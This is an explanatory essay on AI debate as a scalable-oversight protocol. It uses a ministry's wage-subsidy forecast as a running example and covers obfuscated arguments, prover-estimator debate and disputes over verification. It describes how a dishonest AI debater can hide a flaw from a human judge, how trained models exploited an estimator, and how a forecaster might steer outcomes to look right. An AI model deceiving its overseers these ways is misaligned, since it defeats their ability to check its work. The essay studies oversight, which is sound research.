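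*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests another way to catch the liar. The honest debater multiplies two large primes it has chosen and gives the product to a fresh copy of its opponent. If the copy claims there are no factors in an interval that contains one of the primes, the honest debater can disprove the claim by producing that prime. To use this method, the honest debater must invent a problem that looks like the disputed one but whose answer only it knows. This is too hard for some problems, including the kind of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The copy could also answer that it doesn't know, and the proposal doesn't settle how to handle that. In the subsidy debate, System B would have to invent a labour market that System A couldn't distinguish from the real one, and whose response to a subsidy System B already knew.

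### What the judge sees

In one of these debates, the debaters disagree about whether a complicated argument is too likely to contain a flaw for the judge to trust it. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

A judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument on each of two physics questions, and each already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any of the smallest claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

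The judge also can't reject an argument just because the debater reached its conclusion another way. Experts rely on shortcuts and instincts. In a debate they have to justify these to the judge or spell out everything they skipped, so even an honest argument may look nothing like the thinking behind it.

Checking a few steps of a long argument barely helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fatal flaw, and checks 20 steps at random. A sound argument always passes, and a flawed one passes 98% of the time, because the checks have only a 2% chance of including the bad step. Goldman's measure of evidence is the ratio of these two probabilities, 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, so a pass raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to about 50.5%.

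### How many checks it takes

With a single flaw, the chance of finding it is the number of checks divided by the number of steps, so a 90% chance takes 900 checks. If the argument fails only when many steps are wrong, the work falls quickly:

| Flawed steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 900 |
| 10 | 18% | 205 |
| 100 | 88% | 22 |

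These figures hold only if the checker recognises a flawed step on sight. If each check took an hour, 900 checks would take one official about six months, which a ministry might accept for an expensive policy. Finding a single flaw among a million steps with the same assurance would take 900,000 hours, or about 500 years of one official's work.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can support essentially only claims that they could verify themselves. They compare this limit to a class of problems called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may be lying, sends Arthur a single written argument. Arthur can toss coins to decide what to check, but the argument's length and his working time can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. A problem belongs to MA if Merlin can convince Arthur whenever the answer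 is yes and is very unlikely to convince him when the answer is no.

This is much less than the researchers had hoped for. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate reaches PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination would extend it to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. A judge could then trust an argument that nobody would have time to write down. Under the MA limit, the debaters must be able to write the argument out. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough computing power to check all the steps hardly needs a debate, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation but has the same limitation, since System A must write down every step for B to inspect.

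### Experts who know more than they can show

The limit matters if some things worth knowing have no short argument behind them. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's reasoning is compact because it uses concepts that the expert may trust from long experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without having a proof.

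AI systems learn a great deal this way. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model keeps because it worked throughout training. In principle, one debater could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the other could dispute the figure for one half. But a model doesn't store how the rule did on each example, so neither debater would know which figure to dispute.

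Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about slinkies. Videos clearly showed how the springs behaved, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation. The researchers dropped the question because they didn't expect debate to work for a fact the debaters knew only from observation. Economists are often in this position. They can see that hiring rose after a subsidy but still disagree about why.

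The forecast that the wage subsidy will raise youth employment by three percentage points could hide a flaw in this way. System A might support it with 60 plausible intermediate claims about employers, schools and prices. For example, it might claim that small firms will apply for the subsidy as readily as large ones, that colleges will lose fewer than one student in a hundred, and that shops that hire more staff won't need to raise prices. System B forecasts a rise of only one point, because similar subsidies elsewhere achieved about that much. There is good reason to think A's argument is flawed, but B can't identify which claim to challenge.

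Suppose A gives each of the 60 claims a 99.9% chance of being true and B gives each a 97% chance. If the forecast needs all 60 to be true and errors in the claims are independent, it is 94% likely to be right by A's figures and 16% likely by B's. An official who examines any one claim, however, has to decide whether it is 99.9% or 97% likely to be true, and few studies of employers or colleges could settle that. The official would be in the same position if A were honest and had overlooked one mistake.

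### Whether honest arguments look different

Barnes has since listed several reasons why the problem might be rare. It may be hard to construct an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary false claim. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain of reasoning. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be recognisably hard.

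A reply to that comment points out that factoring is unusual because a debater makes no progress until it finds a factor. In most tasks, such as finding the best plan, extra work gradually produces better answers. A judge could therefore give one side more computing time and see whether the verdict changes. A ministry could try this by rerunning the subsidy debate with ten times as much computing time for System B.

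The judge still has to know what a normal argument looks like. Barnes told Filan that a layperson judging a debate about mechanics might find it fishy if someone avoided the usual, simpler argument from energy, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have "no idea" which arguments were reasonable. Officials reading a superhuman analysis would be closer to the quantum physics case. Even if System B found A's approach suspicious, it might not be able to explain why in terms the officials could check.

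B's silence would be stronger evidence for the analysis if the officials knew that B would probably have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano treat the lack of this assurance as part of the problem. A ministry could test B by planting errors in copies of the analysis. If B found 90% of them, its failure to find any in the original would be ten times as likely if the analysis were sound as if it were flawed. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones A's methods produce, in which case the test would make B look more reliable than it is.

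### Whether the flaws are numerous enough to find

Another reply accepts that a single flaw can be hidden but denies that a good argument should depend on a single step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that defends an assumption in a social-science paper by saying that most of the published research supports it. The system lists two thirds of the papers as both correct and supportive. If no more than half actually are, at least a sixth of all the papers are listed wrongly, because 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. A random paper from the list then has at least a one in four chance of being a false entry, since 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4. Nine random checks would find a false entry more than 90% of the time.

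If the system claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry overturns the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. The difference grows when each paper's correctness depends on further claims of the same kind. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, the opponent reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 1,024 attempts. With a one in 50 chance at each level, it takes about 312 million attempts.

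Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. So this reply works for conclusions that rest on a comfortable majority of studies, but not for the employment forecast if that forecast needs all 60 claims to be true.

### Whether later experiments could have detected the problem

Debate has done fairly well in experiments since 2020. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several from 2023 and 2024. Judges in those experiments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models through debate on mathematics problems, and the models' accuracy rose along with their scores from an AI judge. Neither result rules out obfuscation, because a method can improve average accuracy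 and still fail whenever a debater hides a flaw well.

Irving, who first proposed debate, wrote in a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Irving hoped to see more experiments with human participants and new sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed, and would rather use a few well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and have to be right almost every time. Experiments that only look for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, which leaves few places to hide a flaw.

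## The case for trusting only arguments that survive small errors

Under the rules Barnes and Christiano tested, an opponent who knows an argument is flawed still has to show where the flaw is. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent can win by putting sensible probabilities on each step. But an honest system can count on winning only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

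### How prover-estimator debate works

Suppose System A, the prover, defends the forecast that the wage subsidy will raise youth employment by three percentage points. System B, the estimator, makes no arguments of its own and only gives probabilities. The debate runs like this:

1. B gives a probability that A's forecast is right.
2. A says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the forecast into subclaims.
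3. B gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A scoring rule works out what B's new probabilities imply for the forecast. A gains points if B's first probability was wrong in the direction A named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. A picks the subclaim where it thinks B is most mistaken, and the debate continues there from step 2.
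6. When a subclaim is small enough to be a leaf claim, the human judge decides it, and the rule compares B's last probability with the verdict.

B loses whatever A gains, and the stakes rise every round. A also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when B's first probability for A's answer is higher.

Suppose B gives the forecast a 30% chance and A says this is too low. A offers three subclaims, any two of which would establish the forecast. If B gives each an independent 80% chance, these estimates imply a 90% chance for the forecast, which contradicts B's 30%, and A gains about 0.6 times the stake. B could stay consistent by giving each subclaim about 36%. But if A knows that one of them is true, it can move the debate to that subclaim, where B has to defend the 36%.

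In the debate over household payments, B chose which half of the records to dispute, so B first had to find the false figure. In prover-estimator debate, A makes that choice.

### Winning without finding the flaw

Suppose A makes a false forecast that depends on all 20 of its subclaims being true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither system knows which. B assigns a probability of 0% to the forecast and 95% to each subclaim. These probabilities are consistent because B can be certain that exactly one subclaim is false while considering each equally likely to be the false one.

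A now has to say where B is wrong. If A picks a subclaim and says 95% is too low, it gains 0.05 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.95 if it is false. On average it gains

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

Saying that 95% is too high also gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare B to someone reviewing a program whose author put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer may not find the bugs, but can still say there are probably some.

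This works only if B knows as much as A. If A knew which subclaim was false and B didn't, A could steer the debate to that subclaim, say that 95% was too high and collect 0.95. Irving accepted this objection when a commenter raised it, and wrote that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". Using two copies of one model and letting B read A's reasoning might provide that guarantee, but a ministry that bought its estimator from a weaker supplier would not have it.

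Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy A uses, B has a suitable reply that takes only moderately more computing power. The proof gives B equal probabilities for every outcome, then adjusts them repeatedly until A can't tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so the proof shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on B's computation also includes a factor of at least 4^q when A splits a claim into q parts, which is 64 for three parts and about a trillion for 20.

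### Why true claims need stable arguments

B may also be the dishonest one. Suppose the forecast is true, but B gives it a 20% chance, which is 80 points too low. If the forecast depends on 20 subclaims that are all true, B can stay consistent by giving each a 96% chance and saying that at most one is false. An honest A can then find no error larger than four points. If each subclaim depends on 20 more, B can spread each error the same way, and the judge has to distinguish a claim that is certain from one that is 99.8% likely. The physics judges already had trouble being 99% sure.

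Stability limits how thinly B can spread an error. In the current version of the definition, an argument is ρ-stable if

error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim,

starting from the correct answers. If ρ is 2, an 80-point error about the forecast requires an error of at least 40 points about some subclaim, then 20 points about one of its parts, and then 10. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so B's error shrinks no faster than the stakes grow, and B eventually loses more than it gained by lying at the start.

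This definition dates from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the paper's main theorem. The original version, from June 2025, required errors to shrink on the way up, and its main theorem used a ρ of one half. It also assumed that B's probability for each subclaim was close to the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The new definition lets errors grow on the way up, but it uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows for subclaims that fail together. Under it, ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, because B can always claim that the subclaims that matter fail at the same time.

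### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts. Here, rewards are in units of the final round's stake, d is the number of levels of subclaims, and R = 1/ρ^(d+1).

Completeness means that if an honest prover's argument is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, its expected reward is at least R, however powerful the estimator is.

Soundness means that for any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward to at most R times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term.

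A prover that tells the truth on 70% of questions therefore gets at most about 70% of the reward it could get by always telling the truth, so training it to increase its reward should make it more honest.

Only completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can succeed, requires stability. A dishonest prover gains nothing by giving a fragile argument, so the protocol is safe even when nobody knows whether the arguments are stable. However, an honest prover whose only argument is fragile can lose to a dishonest estimator. A ministry that saw an analysis fail therefore could not tell whether it was false or correct but fragile.

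The guarantee also holds only on average. A prover that lies on one question in a thousand loses about a thousandth of its reward, so it could lie about the wage subsidy with little penalty. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 removes this weakness for the same class of arguments. If A splits a claim in too sensitive a way, the opponent can object and A loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. The opponent needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. If A's answer is wrong, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing it. Enough repetitions make exposure almost certain on every question, which suits an audit better than a guarantee about averages.

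### A chain and a majority

Suppose the subsidy forecast depends on 20 steps that must all be right, and errors in them are independent. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the forecast has an 82% chance (0.99^20). If each step has a 97% chance, the forecast's chance falls to 54%.

Now suppose nine independent studies test whether subsidies like this one raise youth employment, each has an 80% chance of being right, and the ministry accepts the majority finding. The majority is right 98.0% of the time. If the ministry has overrated every study and each is right only 78% of the time, the majority is still right 97.1% of the time. When every part is two points less reliable, the chain is 27 points less likely to be right, while the majority is only about one point less likely.

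As with Goldman's advisers, it matters whether the studies are independent. If all nine used the same faulty employment survey, the majority might be right only 80% of the time.

The values of ρ allow for the worst combination of errors. For a chain of 20 true steps, ρ is 20, because any one failure is enough. For nine studies that all agree, five have to fail to reverse the majority, so ρ is 9/5. The gap widens if each step or study rests on further evidence of the same shape. After five levels, the formula from Li and colleagues gives these figures:

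| Shape of the argument at every level | ρ | Leaf claims | Chance that one run exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, all necessary | 20 | 3,200,000 | at least 1 in 3,200,000 |
| Nine studies, split 5 to 4 | 5 | 59,049 | at least 1 in 3,125 |
| Nine studies, split 7 to 2 | 2.33 | 59,049 | at least 1 in 69 |
| Nine studies, all agreeing | 1.8 | 59,049 | at least 1 in 19 |

Debate is no more efficient than picking leaf claims at random when the argument is the chain. But with nine agreeing studies, a few dozen debate runs would probably expose a false conclusion that rests on tens of thousands of leaf claims.

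### Building a forecast that can be checked

A long argument can be stable if it consists of several short chains that separately support the same conclusion. Suppose each of the nine studies counts only if its data are sound, its method is sound and its result applies to this country. That makes 27 claims, more than in the chain. If each claim has a 93% chance of being true and errors are independent, each study is right about 80% of the time and the majority is right about 98% of the time. Lowering the chance for each claim to 91% still leaves the majority right about 95% of the time.

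For the wage subsidy, System A would have to replace its 60 necessary claims with several separate routes to the forecast. One could compare workers just under and just over 25 in an earlier scheme. Others could use regions that introduced a subsidy at different times, payroll records from firms that applied late, or results from abroad. A weaker claim would also help, because "employment will rise by at least one point" can still hold when the routes disagree too much to support "employment will rise by three points". Long chains of reasoning are best kept to the arithmetic, where a program can check every step. Economists have already gathered evidence, for other reasons, on whether real policy findings hold up under small changes in their assumptions.

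The ministry can test for fragility itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers who combine many studies routinely drop one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to human judgements by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much.

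Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any argument a judge could check in full has a stable version if every judgement in it has enough independent support. Their method adds evidence for each judgement and takes a majority vote over it, an approach that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If System A presents nine studies as separate when they share a survey, the vote can give the wrong answer, and the estimator has to argue as though that answer were right. In this version, safety does depend on the evidence being independent, and a dishonest prover has a reason to make it look independent when it isn't. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. A ministry could at least ask where each study's data came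 from.

### What the judge has to get right

Like doubly-efficient debate, the main theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, so it assumes the judge evaluates every leaf claim correctly. The voting version allows for some mistakes, but only if they are largely independent.

A commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people were consistently biased, for instance by finding claims with a positive tone more probable. Steiner thought A would win because it chooses how to word the subclaims. B could predict the biased answers, but those might contradict each other, and A could then penalise B either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent.

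Irving replied that debate is a shortcut through a huge computation made of human judgements. If the judgements are biased, the full computation can give a bad answer, and a faithful shortcut would reproduce it. Some protocols may resist some kinds of bias, but Irving called the problem "a big issue". As an example, Irving said that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Officials may also be optimistic about new employment schemes, and if so, asking more of them would not help.

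### Whether the result should change anyone's mind

Barnes praised the proof when it came out but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, where the honest physics arguments were also long and needed most of their steps to be right. Barnes noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The 2026 definition relaxes the condition by letting errors grow by a factor of ρ, but a long chain still has a ρ as large as its length.

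Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, was less sure. Pfau suggested that the result should significantly change the views of many people, who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real objection was that B's winning strategy might require too many resources to matter in practice.

Barnes has the stronger argument about which true claims a judge can accept. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. The theorem changes that limit only slightly. It does help against false claims, because under its assumptions a liar no longer benefits from hiding a flaw, and the judge doesn't have to work out which long arguments look suspicious.

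Barnes would like a protocol that also accepts fragile arguments when the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw. The proof of the primality test would qualify, but the claims about the factors of RSA-2048 would not.

Barnes and Irving want deeper human debates. Pfau would also test how often stable arguments exist outside formal subjects. Pfau proposed a debate over whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau noted that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate. Much of the wage-subsidy analysis has the same difficulty, since a labour economist's sense that a result looks too good may not divide into separate pieces of evidence.

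In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on the protocol itself, starting with one of about a billion parameters. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. Training did not make the debates more truthful. The trained models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, because training by small adjustments is not guaranteed to reach the strategies that the theorem describes. That may be right, since the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them. But in the runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so we can infer little from the experiment about models that can follow the rules.

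## The case that predictions about society cannot be checked step by step

Some sceptics think most important questions cannot be broken into claims small enough for a judge to check. They argue that computer scientists are optimistic about verification because they study problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and that predictions about society are a different kind of problem.

### Programs that stop

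John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, makes this argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as Sudoku, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Wentworth points out that this belief only concerns problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition, so we can't infer anything from it about problems outside NP.

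Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of determining whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops rather than running forever. Generating a program that halts is trivial, since it can print a single word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that verification is impossible in general, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

One reply is to require the program's author to supply some evidence. Computer Things, a software newsletter, notes that the author can state how many steps the program takes, and the verifier can run it for that many steps to see if it stops. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot and colleagues give a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones.

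Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, replied that for any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it, because the verifier can ignore the proof and rerun the method that produced it. This is correct, but it doesn't help a ministry that can't rerun the AI system's work.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied that people's intuitions about verification come from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it is difficult, but the customer can ask for a taller one. A ministry could likewise send back any analysis it can't follow, although it would then reject some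 sound ones.

Wentworth answered that this strategy fails against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the verifier so completely that it won't know there is anything to send back. Wentworth also argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching each fraud.

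They also disagreed about software security. Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but argued that it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. If the reasoning is too hard to follow, the person making the claim can demonstrate the hole by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people who are fooled by a flaw don't usually find out about it.

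Christiano's argument is convincing for software, where running an attack shows whether it works. A ministry has no equivalent test. If System B predicts that employers will replace 26-year-olds with 24-year-olds, it can't run the subsidy to demonstrate this. A pilot scheme in one region would come closest, but it would take years, and employers might respond to it differently than to a national policy.

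### Properties that nobody thinks to check

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth takes the argument further, claiming that most of the goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways the buyer didn't notice but would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly positioned screen gives its owner a sore neck, and the owner takes a long time to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. Buyers therefore can't check everything that matters, and Wentworth expects the same when people delegate work to AI. A ministry that checks only cost and employment might approve a subsidy that leads firms to stop training apprentices.

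Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, objected that this misdescribes Christiano, who doesn't think verification is generally easy. According to Xu, Christiano is decent at hiring because he recognises how hard it is to verify that someone is good at their job. Rohin Shah, who shares much of Christiano's view, said that Wentworth had replaced the claim that verification is easier than generation with the claim that verification is easy. A fridge with hidden flaws is evidence against the first claim only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws.

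Shah is right that these are different claims, but a weak verifier needs something close to the second to be true. If human experts would need 5,000 years to write an analysis and 500 years to check it, the ministry can't verify it, even though verification is ten times easier than generation.

Two of Wentworth's other examples are closer to policy. In one, 100 workers each make a part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may never learn whether their part caused the failure. In the other, a reader can't tell from a biology paper alone whether its result is correct. More computing power wouldn't help in either case, because the information is missing. Similarly, if a subsidy forecast based on 60 claims turns out to be wrong, the ministry may not be able to work out which claims were wrong.

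### Forecasts that don't come from their stated reasons

An AI system that forecasts employment from learned patterns can still write a list of reasons for the forecast. If those reasons had no effect on the forecast, a judge who checks all of them has not checked how the system produced it.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts can depend heavily on something other than reasoning about the event. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that researchers had shown it. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so anyone who knew the price could predict the model's forecast almost exactly. Good Judgment sells forecasts by humans, so it has an interest in pointing this out.

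A verifier can detect this kind of dependence without reading any reasons, by changing the inputs and seeing whether the forecast changes. Suppose System A cites a study of how employers responded to lower wage costs. The ministry could halve the study's result and rerun the system. If the forecast stays at three points, it wasn't really based on the study. This test shows whether the stated reasons affect the forecast, but not whether the forecast is right.

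### What counts as a good policy

The claim that a policy "will do good" is harder to check than a claim about employment because people haven't agreed on what "do good" means. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best by one's own long-term values. A buyer can't write down a test for this. If an AI supplied a proof that one fridge was best, the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

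A commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem, because no amount of computing power can settle the choice until someone says what makes a fridge good. By contrast, counting the ways to make a long logical formula true has an exact definition, so a computer with enough time could try every case, even though the answer may be very hard to verify.

The same is true of the subsidy. Suppose it brings 120,000 young people into work and puts 30,000 older people out of work. A minister who counts every job equally sees a net gain of 90,000 jobs, but one who thinks losing a job is four times as bad as failing to find one sees no gain. Better evidence about employers won't settle how to weigh the jobs lost against the jobs gained, but ministers can decide that themselves and ask the AI system only for the two forecasts.

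This works only if the list of consequences is complete. Like other negative claims, the claim that nothing is missing has no short proof.

### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. The models described how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships on which the model relies. This is known as the Lucas critique. A simple model of the wage subsidy might say that

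percentage rise in youth employment = β × percentage cut in wage costs,

where economists estimate β from an earlier scheme. According to the Lucas critique, β may be different under a different policy.

Suppose the earlier scheme lasted one year, cut wage costs by 10% and raised youth employment by 4%, so β was 0.4. Suppose also that three quarters of the rise came from firms that hired people a year early to claim the subsidy before it ended. If the new subsidy is permanent, firms have no reason to hurry, so the same cut raises employment by only 1% and β is 0.1. An analysis that used the old β would overstate the effect fourfold, even if its data and arithmetic were correct.

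This is a strong argument against trusting a model just because it fits the past, but it is a weaker argument against checking step by step. The faulty step, assuming that employers will treat a permanent subsidy like a temporary one, is easy to state. System B can challenge it, and the judge can look up when the old scheme ended.

Economists have also tried to build the response into their models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed a way to simulate a policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations adjust to the policy. The method assumes people form expectations rationally, which is another claim a judge can't look up. The Lucas critique therefore helps an opponent find the weak point in an argument, but the judge may still not know what β should be.

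### When people respond to the forecast

Forecasts can also change what they predict, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) gives the examples of election polls, which affect how people vote, and pandemic forecasts, which can affect how a disease spreads.

Suppose the subsidy would raise youth employment by 1.5 points if nobody published a forecast. Each point in a published forecast makes firms more confident and adds half a point. If the ministry publishes a forecast of p points, the actual rise will be

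g(p) = 1.5 + 0.5p.

If the ministry published a forecast of a one-point rise, the actual rise would be two points. A forecast of five would lead to a rise of four. A forecast of three would be right, but only because the ministry published it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a self-consistent forecast like the one above can exist. Their proofs rely on the fact that if the outcome has a limited range and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, the graph of g must cross the line where the outcome equals the forecast.

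Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find reliable forecasts even when a small change in the forecast makes an event's probability jump. In one example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will be right on average. Perdomo proves that forecasters can learn to do this from experience, without knowing in advance how people respond.

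However, the learning takes many rounds. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to about one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 rounds, and more once the constants in the theorem are included. The method might suit a school that predicts which pupils will drop out, but not a government that predicts the effects of a national wage subsidy, which it introduces only once.

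Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can give no useful information. In the example, the event happens about half the time and the forecast is always about 50%. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst of any fixed forecast. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would fall to 0.01. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes predicting an outcome from steering it, either of which can earn a good score. A ministry should worry about steering, because an AI system could publish a gloomy forecast that discourages firms from hiring and then get credit for being right.

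It is still possible to check the forecast, because the debaters can dispute claims about how firms respond to publication like any others in the argument. The effect of publication may also be very small. If each point of the published forecast added only 0.05 points to a rise that would otherwise be 2.85, a forecast that ignored the effect would be wrong by about 0.14 points. A small effect seems more realistic for a wage subsidy, since few employers read ministry forecasts. The problem is more serious for bank runs and elections, where people watch the forecasts closely.

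### How predictable people's lives are

A different sceptical argument is that nobody can predict society well, however they reason. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

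The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, which they used to build their models. The organisers then scored the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The measure was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error from always guessing the average).

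A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical error was only about 11% smaller than that of guessing the average for the first two outcomes, and less than 3% smaller for the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

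Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found that machine learning improved little on a simple procedure across a much wider range of outcomes. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) found that more extensive records did not make births easy to predict. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the original study to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

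These results weaken the argument about learned patterns. If complex models barely beat a model with four variables, they contain little knowledge that people can't state, at least about these outcomes. An official could use the simple model, check every coefficient and lose almost no accuracy.

We can learn much less from them about the wage subsidy, because a policy forecast concerns averages. If each of 4 million young people independently had a 65% chance of being in work, nobody could predict which ones would have jobs, but the share in work would typically vary by only about 0.02 percentage points. Large errors in national forecasts come from events that affect many people at once, such as recessions.

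A policy's effect can also be well known even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a trial offers the subsidy to a random half of 100,000 young people, and it raises their employment rate from 62% to 65%. Predicting each person's employment from whether they received the offer would give an R² of about 0.001, far below the scores in the Fragile Families Challenge. The trial would still measure the three-point difference to within about 0.6 points. Salganik and colleagues similarly note that understanding can come from causal inference as well as prediction. They also warn that their results cover only six outcomes in one study.

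### Whether humans are already near the limit

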